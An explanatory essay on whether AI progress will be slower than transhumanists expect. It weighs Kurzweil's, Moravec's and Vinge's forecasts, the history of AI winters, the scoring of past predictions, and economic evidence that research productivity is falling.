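# Will progress in AI be slower than transhumanists expect? What sets the pace of technological change

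## What transhumanists expect and what slower progress would mean

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, such as ageing, disease and the fixed size of the brain. *ANNOUNCEMENT* (Bostrom, 1998), a notice to a mailing list, reported the first issue of the Journal of Transhumanism and invited readers to join the World Transhumanist Association. Many transhumanists put dates on what they expect. In most of these timetables, artificial intelligence (AI) matches human abilities first, and human life changes soon afterwards through radical life extension, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and direct links between brains and computers. The best-known dates, 2029 and 2045, come from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil.

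Many economists, engineers and historians think the changes transhumanists expect will take much longer. They don't all mean the same thing by that, and both sides often use evidence about one kind of slowness to argue about another.

### The predictions and their dates

The argument behind most of the dates comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a still better one, and so on, causing an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

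The argument includes no rates of improvement, but whether there is an explosion depends on how the gains change from one redesign to the next. If the first redesign improves the machine by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on, each machine still designs a better one, but the total improvement levels off at about 21%.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted that forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and replaced it with a later one. He expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called it the Singularity, a point past which our models of the world stop working. He compared it to the evolution of human intelligence.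 Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would bring a similar jump in speed. He saw several ways to create it, including computer networks, close human-computer interfaces and biological improvement of the brain, but he based his date largely on the steady trend in computer hardware. He also expected the software to be hard to write, and thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only once hardware was well past the power of a human brain.

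Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the most explicit estimate of the hardware needed to match the human brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) starts from the retina, because biologists understand fairly well what it does and robot vision programs do something similar. The retina handles about ten images a second, each of about a million points. A program needs roughly 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec estimates that matching it takes 100 trillion instructions a second.

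Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue ran at about a thirtieth of that rate, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a loose check, since Moravec had no independent way to determine that fraction. He then extrapolated the falling cost of computing and concluded that machines with the required power would be available for about $1,000 each in the 2020s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a similar comparison of brain and hardware and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

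Moravec's own estimates had changed a good deal by then, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he thought a trillion operations a second would be enough, and that an Apollo-style effort costing a few billion dollars could achieve this in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he thought 10 trillion were needed, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the requirement to 100 trillion and lowered the computer's price to $1,000, but kept the date at about 2030 because computing had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed.

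In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that judges exchanging text messages with a machine and with people could not tell which was which. In 2005 he put the Singularity at about 2045. He keeps both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He uses the word "Singularity" in a more physical sense than Vinge did. He expects people to merge with AI by connecting their brains to artificial neurons in the cloud, which would multiply their intelligence millions of times. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes an older version of the claim, in which the increase was a billionfold. Kurzweil also notes that forecasts on the website Metaculus had at one point moved up to 2026, which put him in "the slow-timelines camp". Progress could therefore be slower than some forecasters expect and still be on Kurzweil's schedule.

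The hardware estimate behind the 2029 date did change. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil put the brain at 20,000 trillion calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said he had assumed about one trillion, though he may have misspoken. He had written in 2001 that even errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years. But at the sixteen-month doubling time in his 2024 book, a factor of 20,000 takes about 19 years.

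In the same interview he said the best recent machines perform 135 billion calculations a second per dollar. At that rate a thousand dollars buys 135 trillion calculations a second, ignoring differences between kinds of calculation. That meets Moravec's requirement on Moravec's schedule, but it is about 1/150 of what Kurzweil's essay had projected for 2023. By Moravec's estimate, at least, a lack of cheap hardware is no longer a reason to expect human-level AI to be late.

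### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls the trend behind his dates the law of accelerating returns. In the 2024 book, he says that the cost of information technologies such as computing falls exponentially because each improvement helps people design the next. His original version, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil 2001), is broader and covers every evolutionary process, including biology. In this version, the better methods from one stage help to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of exponential growth also rises. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it.

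The essay includes a small mathematical model, in which V is computing power per dollar and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, so W grows exponentially. If spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, and new knowledge arrives in proportion to N times V, the result is a "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The essay's final formula grows more slowly than that, because it simplifies to an exponential in the square of time.) The model's strong assumption is that doubling computing power doubles the rate at which new knowledge arrives, however much people already know. Critics of the law dispute this assumption, arguing that ideas get harder to find.

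Kurzweil bases his case for thinking machines on the calculating speed per $1,000 of 49 machines, which he plotted across the twentieth century. He found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He argues that this trend should outlast any one technology. By his count, chips were the fifth technology to drive it, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

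The data on price and speed do not cover the last step, from calculation to intelligence. Kurzweil grants that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". For the software, he favoured copying the design of the brain, first with scanners and later with blood-cell-sized robots in the brain's capillaries. He also mentioned training large neural networks (programs loosely modelled on nerve cells) to read documents, and this approach, which he favoured less, led to today's AI.

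Moravec offered some evidence that AI's abilities improve as computers get faster. A computer doing one million instructions a second could track a white line, and one doing 100 million could follow a road. Programs became good at reading printed text when widely available machines reached 10 million. These examples are decent evidence that slow computers hold AI back, but much weaker evidence that fast computers are enough.

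### Four kinds of growth

People in this debate appeal to four kinds of growth. Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, so the doubling time is constant. Logistic growth begins like exponential growth but flattens as it nears a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve. Hyperbolic growth has a growth rate that rises with the level, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

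| Year | Linear: adds 1 a year | Exponential: doubles every year | Logistic: similar start, ceiling of 1,000 | Hyperbolic: 12 ÷ (12 − year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 60 | 2 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 204 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 506 | 6 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 804 | no finite value |

The values in the hyperbolic column stay low for ten years. The first doubling takes six years, the next three, the next one and a half, and in year 12 the value becomes infinite. This is the pure form of Good's explosion, and the only one of the four curves with a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil uses the word only as a metaphor and points out that exponential growth never becomes infinite. But he also writes that in the early 2020s we entered the "sharply steepening part of the exponential curve", which is a mistake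 because exponential curves have no such part. Where the curve seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

In year 4, the exponential and logistic columns differ by about 1.5%. While the logistic curve is far from its ceiling, it falls short of the exponential by about the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so at 1% of the ceiling it is about 1% behind. Measurements of technology are rarely precise enough to detect such a small gap. The first few rows would look the same with a ceiling of a million instead of 1,000, so an observer in year 4 couldn't infer the ceiling from the data. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence that a trend will continue. All exponential trends eventually end, but predicting when requires knowing what might limit them.

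Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but claims that a new S-curve begins before the old one flattens, so the chain as a whole stays exponential. Moravec gives an example from within a single technology. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were near 3 micrometres, experienced engineers wrote articles arguing that they could not get much smaller. Manufacturers then moved to light of shorter wavelength, lower voltages and better insulators, and progress sped up. But new S-curves do not arise automatically from old ones, so someone has to find each one.

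### What to measure in AI

Kurzweil's graphs show calculations per dollar, which is an input to AI. Capability, meaning what a system can do when tested, has to be measured separately.

Most of these systems are language models or are built on them. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, piece by piece, using billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers. The program predicts the next piece of an existing text, and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly. This repeats an enormous number of times. Developers usually then train the model further on human ratings, or on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run the system. Developers can get a better model by using more compute or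 by improving algorithmic efficiency, which means finding methods that need less compute for the same result.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Since no score can exceed 100%, progress on a single benchmark has to slow as scores approach that limit, even if the models are improving as fast as ever. Two measures are designed to avoid this problem. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. It finds out how long skilled people need for each of many tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (or, for a stricter version, 80% of the time). A model with a 50% horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may finish them in minutes, and its horizon doesn't measure how long it can run. The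 research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. The ECI can be used to compare old and new models even if they never took the same test.

### Three meanings of "slower"

People who predict slow progress may mean that AI capability will improve more slowly than it has, with longer doubling times and fewer points a year on the ECI. Vinge described an extreme case, in which the Singularity never happens. He thought hardware performance would then start to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. He wrote that this would probably look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress. The economist John Quiggin also means capability when he sums up *The Singularity has been postponed*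 (2026) by saying that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away.

A different claim is that capability will keep growing at its present pace without speeding itself up. AI might help with AI research, but the trend could stay exponential because each further improvement takes more effort. This would rule out Good's intelligence explosion, but it would not by itself undermine Kurzweil's 2029 date, which he got by extending a trend without assuming a runaway. I think both camps often get this wrong. A steady exponential is fast enough to pass human performance on many tasks, and fast progress alone is not evidence of a feedback loop.

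The delay may instead lie outside the laboratory, with AI capability advancing quickly while hospitals, courts and building sites change little. A technology goes through several stages before it changes how people live. The invention stage ends when someone shows that the technology can work. In product development, a company makes it reliable, affordable and legal to sell. In diffusion, it spreads through firms, professions and households until they work differently. The stages overlap, and people keep inventing throughout, but each stage can take a long time.

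Self-driving cars are a good example. In the late 1990s, Moravec could already point to long road trips by Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's experimental vehicle. In 2024 Kurzweil was still explaining the delay, telling Science Friday that self-driving cars had been held up because people do not want any accidents. He does not expect a similar delay for AI in general. In the same interview, he said that railways took decades to eliminate jobs but that such changes now happen very quickly. This claim is about how quickly technology spreads, so graphs of computing power cannot support it.

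An engineer can consistently think that AI is improving faster than ever and will match skilled people at most desk work by 2029, but that regulators, clinical trials, old equipment and habit will keep ordinary life recognisable until well after 2045. She expects capability to advance quickly and its effects to arrive slowly, so she agrees with Kurzweil about 2029 and doubts him about 2045. A jump in benchmark scores should not change her mind about 2045, nor should a survey showing that few firms use AI change her mind about 2029.

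## Earlier booms in AI and how predictions fared

In the 1950s and 1960s, leading researchers expected machines to match people within a generation. A second boom followed in the 1980s. After each boom, governments and companies cut their spending on the field for years, a period now called an AI winter. Sceptics often cite the two winters as a reason to doubt present forecasts, but the strength of that argument depends on why the booms ended.

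### The first boom and the first winter

In 1955 four researchers proposed a two-month study at Dartmouth College, in which ten people would try to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems by the end of the summer. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

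They had some grounds for confidence. Computers already did calculations that only skilled people could do, and nobody had a strong reason to think that understanding a sentence, which a small child can manage, would be harder. Machine translation was one of the first fields to show that it was much harder. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. The approach failed on ordinary text, because choosing the right meaning of a word often takes knowledge of the world. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example of "The box was in the pen". To translate it, a program has to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human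 translators, and most American funding for it stopped.

Programs that searched for solutions ran into combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position. A program that checks every line four moves deep, counting both players' moves, examines about 1.5 million positions. At ten moves deep, it examines almost 3,000 trillion. A computer a million times faster can search only about four moves deeper. Methods that worked on toy problems therefore failed on realistic ones, and faster hardware alone couldn't solve this problem.

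In Britain, the Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, so it asked an outsider, the Cambridge applied mathematician James Lighthill, to assess the field. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he found respectable progress in automating particular tasks and in using computers to model the nervous system. He was much harsher about the general work meant to connect the two, which he called "Building Robots", and doubted that AI was a coherent field without it. He also called progress in speech recognition and translation "very disappointing". John McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, complained that Lighthill named many authors he had consulted but no specific papers. British academics and funders still lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. In the United States, Congress had already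 told the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose, and by the mid-1970s the department had cut back its open-ended AI work.

Progress restarted in an area that Lighthill had praised, the use of programs to work out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. The best-known of these programs, Stanford's DENDRAL, used rules supplied by chemists to avoid much of the search through possible structures. Researchers concluded that a program could do useful work if it contained detailed knowledge of a narrow subject.

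### Expert systems and the second winter

An expert system is a program that applies hundreds or thousands of "if this, then that" rules, which its builders get by interviewing specialists. In 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using one, later called XCON, to choose the components for customers' orders, and by the mid-1980s people credited it with saving the company about $40 million a year. Other companies set up AI departments, and many bought Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run Lisp, the programming language of most American AI research.

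Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that would reason, hold conversations and translate. The machines were to have many processors working in parallel on logical inference. The project cost more than ¥50 billion over ten years. Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, whose section on "knowledge-based systems" ended the country's AI winter.

The obstacle this time was getting experts' knowledge into the programs. Specialists often can't state the rules they follow, and each new rule may conflict with old ones. XCON eventually had more than 10,000 rules, and its engineers had to keep rewriting them as the products changed. Expert systems were also brittle, giving absurd answers to cases slightly outside their rules. The Fifth Generation engineers did build working parallel machines, but fast inference was little use without a way to supply the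 knowledge, and mass-produced chips were catching up with specialised hardware. By 1987 ordinary workstations using such chips ran Lisp about as well as Lisp machines for much less money, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed.

A move from writing rules to learning from data ended the second winter. In the 1990s, banks began using neural networks to read handwritten cheques, a kind of task Lighthill had called "incomparably more difficult" than reading print. The larger change came in 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips got about 15% of the images wrong in a major recognition contest, compared with 26% for the runner-up. It used deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which later led to today's language models.

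Faster computers made that result possible, but so did a change of method that the people planning around logic machines had not expected, which counts against forecasting from hardware alone. The history also weakens the sceptics' case, because researchers later found ways around the obstacles that stopped both booms, though these had looked fundamental at the time.

### Always twenty years away

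*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to check AI forecasts in bulk. It used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year given a 50% chance if there was one. If a forecast covered only partial AI or superintelligence, Armstrong used its date without correcting it.

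The 95 predictions of AI's arrival that Armstrong and Sotala examined varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between forecasters were common. But 34 of them, or 36%, put AI between 16 and 25 years after the forecaster was writing. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. It did not hold, since only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate chose a date within five years of their expected death.

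Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they took for "expert" recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession. Of the people working specifically on human-level AI, 54% predicted it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 47% of futurists and 27% of other AI researchers. The samples are tiny, but if the gap is real, the habit of predicting AI in about twenty years is found mainly among people who had chosen to work on it or write about it.

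Forecasters may be right to keep saying that AI is twenty years away. If the missing idea has a 3.4% chance of being found each year, the median date is always about twenty years in the future. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish insight, which people can't schedule, from "grind", which they can, because it takes only work and money. Forecasters who extrapolate computing power to a date for AI assume that only grind remains, which wasn't true in the 1960s or the 1980s.

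Kurzweil is unusual here, because his date has stayed at 2029 since 1999.

### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* also made many detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 for 2009 and judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The 86% accuracy his admirers often quote comes from this count.

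To get an independent check of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, Stuart Armstrong split them into 172 statements for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group, recruited through a site called Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot reported the results in *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

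| Scorer | Target year | True, or nearly | False, or nearly | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% | 12% partly correct |
| Nine volunteers (*Assessing Kurzweil*) | 2009 | 42% | 46% | about 12% undecided |
| Youtopia volunteers (*Assessing Kurzweil*) | 2009 | 30% | 57% | about 13% undecided |
| 34 volunteers (Slashdot) | 2019 | 24% | 67% | 10% undecided |

The programmer Dan Luu graded even more strictly in *futurist predictions* and found 7% of a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions accurate. He scored two other well-known futurists similarly, with 3% for Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon, so Kurzweil's record isn't unusually bad for the profession.

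Much of the gap between 86% and 42% comes from how broadly people interpret the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marks this correct, arguing that a phone or music player is a personal computer and people carry them in their pockets. His evidence includes a jacket with 18 pockets. Most readers in 1999 would have expected something else. His interpretations are sometimes reasonable, since a smartphone plainly is a computer. Some volunteers may also not have known which products were on sale.

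The score also depends on how the scorer divides the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. The prediction scores 50% if the halves are counted separately and 0% if the whole sentence must be true. Many of the predictions depend on the same trend in computing, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

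One of Kurzweil's near misses was his prediction of a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. He points out that IBM was building one for 2012. He also argues that if a machine passes the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029, his vision will still have been "essentially correct", because his critics expect it to take centuries. That is a fair answer to someone who says it will never happen, but it doesn't help us decide whether progress will be slower than he expects, because it counts late predictions as right. Kurzweil also has a stake in the outcome. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that Singularity University, which he co-founded, charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course on exponential technologies.

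The volunteers' scores are more useful for this question, and they fell from 42% for predictions ten years ahead to 24% for those twenty years ahead. Kurzweil mostly erred by expecting too much too soon, especially from virtual reality. He predicted that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available by 2019, and every volunteer who rated that claim marked it false. He did better on software, where speech recognition and translation apps arrived close to his date. Two of his failed predictions, that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, came true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had existed for years, but people had preferred not to use it.

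This record isn't enough to correct Kurzweil's later dates, because the scores are consistent with more than one kind of error. If he is usually ten years early, 2029 becomes 2039. If things usually take twice as long as he thinks, the thirty years from 1999 become sixty, and the date is 2059. The better record on software also suggests that no single correction fits everything he predicted.

### The sceptics' record

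Sceptics have been harder to prove wrong because few of them give dates. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is an exception. In 2018 he published dated predictions, running to 2050, about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year (Brooks 2019, *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*).

The most important early critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. His 1965 paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* described a pattern in which early success led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulty, then disappointment. He argued that human language is full of ambiguity which people resolve from context, and that much human skill is unconscious and can't be captured in explicit rules. Over the next twenty years he proved right about nearly all of this, and expert systems failed for much the reason he gave.

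Dreyfus was right that written rules weren't enough to produce intelligence, but he wrongly inferred that digital computers weren't enough either. He thought the limit of what they could do might be near, and that nobody could use them to work directly towards building intelligent machines. In 1967 a chess program called Mac Hack beat him. Stronger evidence against his view came from neural networks, which run on digital computers and turned out to pick up context and unspoken patterns from examples.

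The Winograd schema challenge, which Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed about 2012, poses the same kind of problem as Bar-Hillel's. It asks questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". The designers intended the questions to require common sense, and expected programs that only picked up statistical patterns in text to do badly. By 2019 language models were answering about 90% of them correctly. Some researchers replied that the test had been easier to get around than anyone thought. They may be right, but the prediction about what programs couldn't do was still wrong.

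Later critics have also had mixed results. In 2011 Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" would slow research on the mind and that human-level software would need a deep scientific understanding of it. Developers then built very capable language models without that understanding. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, but larger models soon improved greatly on exams, programming and mathematics. His complaint that such systems confidently invent facts has held up much better. Developers have also partly taken his advice to combine them with conventional software, by letting models write and run programs. John Searle argued in 1980, using his "Chinese room" thought experiment, that a program could behave exactly like a person who understands Chinese and still understand nothing. His argument therefore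 implies no limit on performance.

Sceptics have often been right about why a current method would fail, but they have a worse record when predicting that no other method would work or that the same method wouldn't improve.

### The hype cycle and Amara's law

Many people routinely expect new technologies to go through disappointment and then recovery. In the 1990s the consultancy Gartner began to draw this pattern as a "hype cycle", in which expectations for a new technology rise rapidly to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", and slowly recover to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Amara's law, named after the futurist Roy Amara, is the related saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

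Both describe the internet reasonably well, but people looking for examples tend to remember technologies that recovered. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, went through Gartner's charts for 2000 to 2016 and found more than 200 technologies. Only a handful moved through the stages in roughly the expected order. More than 50 appeared in only one year, and some important technologies never appeared. His check is informal and depends on Gartner's own placings, which are judgements, but it gives little support for treating the hype cycle as a law. In 2013, Harro van Lente and colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors and found that the shape of the hype varied greatly.

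Amara's law is harder to test, since the short run has no defined length. Kurzweil's record is a small counterexample, as his twenty-year forecasts overshot more often than his ten-year ones. The hype cycle tracks expectations, which can fall while the technology improves. Gartner placed generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material) at the peak in 2023 and in the trough by 2025, while the models were improving and their developers' sales were growing.

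### Two winters as a base rate

Past failures are some evidence that the next AI boom will fail too. Suppose someone starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After seeing two booms that both failed, they should give the next one a 75% chance of failing. But two cases are weak evidence, and a true rate as low as 37% would still be plausible. The estimate also depends on how they count booms, since machine translation and expert systems could be separate cases or parts of larger ones. Deep learning has been booming since about 2012, already longer than the expert-system boom lasted.

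An AI winter is a fall in funding and confidence, and capability doesn't necessarily stop improving during one. In both winters, computers kept getting faster while small groups worked on the methods that later succeeded.

The causes of the earlier downturns don't apply very well today. Nobody has to write down a language model's knowledge rule by rule, and the models now do the open-ended translation and conversation that earlier programs managed only in demonstrations. Government grants paid for most of the first boom, and in the 1980s the whole AI industry, including its hardware, was worth a few billion dollars a year at most. The largest AI developers now earn tens of billions a year from customers. This makes them less dependent on one committee's opinion, but they also spend enormous sums, and investors could still decide that the returns are too low.

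A better version of the sceptics' argument is that well-informed people in 1957 and again in 1982 saw no obstacle big enough to stop them, and were wrong both times. Being unable to name an obstacle today is therefore weak evidence that none exists. This is a good reason to distrust narrow ranges of dates, including late ones, but it gives no particular reason to expect an obstacle to appear before 2029 rather than after.

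A third winter would also hurt some predictions more than others. If one began in 2027 and lasted ten years, about as long as Britain's, Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 would probably fail unless machines had already fulfilled it. When the winter ended, researchers would still have about eight years before 2045, and they would keep everything they had learned before funding was cut.

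## Research effort and exponential trends over decades

Kurzweil's dates assume that exponential trends in computing will continue for decades. Every doubling depends on people doing research, and economists have found that the amount required has risen enormously.

### Growth as effort times productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth rate of a technology into two factors:

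growth rate = research productivity × research effort

If a technology improves by 10% a year with 100 researchers and still improves by 10% a year with 200, research productivity has halved. Many economic models assume that it stays constant. In these models, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever, and twice as many researchers would double the growth rate.

In the working paper that preceded the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured effort by dividing research spending by the average income of men with a university degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired, even if some of it was spent on equipment. It also partly corrects for talent, since a company that hires less able people pays them less.

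"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its main example, with transistor counts doubling about every two years. That is growth of 41% a year, or about 35% with continuous compounding, the rate the paper uses. If the law held exactly from 1971 to 2014, transistor counts grew about three-million-fold. The growth rate stayed roughly the same throughout, while research effort at the main chip companies and their suppliers rose 18-fold. Research productivity must therefore have fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of 6.8% a year. Companies had to double their research effort about every ten years to keep transistor counts doubling about every two.

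The 18-fold rise depends on which research is counted. Much of Intel's later spending may have had nothing to do with Moore's law, because only 8% of its patents were for semiconductors by 2010, compared with 75% in 1970. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, they found an 8-fold rise. A broader count gave a 26-fold rise.

These figures contradict the assumption in Kurzweil's model that new knowledge arrives in proportion to computing power. Chip designers had far better computers every decade, so under that assumption chips should have improved at an ever faster rate, but the rate stayed level even with 18 times the research effort. The data fit his more modest claim that the trend stays exponential while people keep putting more resources into it.

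Bloom and colleagues found similar declines elsewhere:

| What improved | Period | Change in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Wheat yields (seeds and crop protection) | 1969–2009 | up 2-fold | down 3.8-fold |
| Cotton yields (seeds and crop protection) | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up about 1.7-fold |
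| Heart-disease deaths averted (per clinical trial) | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |
| Sales of 469 US firms | three decades | up 3.8-fold | down 9-fold |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing at about 1.5% a year. Cotton is an exception to the general decline in research productivity if the measure of research effort includes work on pesticides and herbicides.

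For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by publications and clinical trials, and results by years of life saved. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But between 1975 and the mid-1980s, cancer research had become more productive, so ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder. The size of the decline also depends heavily on how effort is measured. If all cancer publications are counted instead of only trials, productivity fell by a factor of just 1.2 between 1975 and 2006.

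The results for firms are weaker evidence because they rely on growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or revenue per worker as a sign of new ideas. Firms tend to grow more slowly as they get older and larger, whatever happens to their research. Still, research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms sampled, by around 10% a year on average.

### Objections to the measurements

The most thorough criticism is by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They object first to the definition of an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number, because chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. The definition also changes between fields. An idea is a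 percentage improvement in yield for crops, but a fixed number of years of life for medicine.

In their published reply, Bloom and his co-authors said that ideas have no natural unit, so they had asked whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve. This question is narrower than their article's title suggests, but it is the one that matters for Kurzweil's dates. Guzey and colleagues accept that the answer doesn't depend on how an idea is defined.

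Their criticism of the figure for the whole economy is stronger. That figure relies on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In the United States, productivity by this measure fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though income per person had doubled. Recessions, bad management and free products such as Wikipedia all affect the measure, so it is a poor guide to how much people are inventing.

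Guzey and colleagues also tried to eliminate the decline in research productivity for chips. They started with the 8-fold rise in effort instead of the 18-fold one, then assumed that half of semiconductor research now has other aims, such as better solar cells, and that the average researcher produces a quarter as many ideas because the most talented people have moved into software. Together, these two assumptions cancel the rise. If working at large old companies also makes researchers half as productive, chip ideas would have become easier to find. But Guzey and colleagues chose the sizes of the last three adjustments themselves, and all three reduce the decline. They also say it is extremely unlikely that the true effort stayed constant.

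The blog Nintil asked whether Intel had distorted the result. Intel spent far more on research than any other chip company in the data, and its rival AMD later improved its processors much faster with much less money. Intel may have got worse at research while ideas remained as easy to find as ever. Nintil repeated the calculation without Intel, using only the manufacturer TSMC and the companies that make chip-making tools. Research effort still rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015, doubling every six or seven years. This was even faster than in the original calculation, though TSMC was a young company for much of that time.

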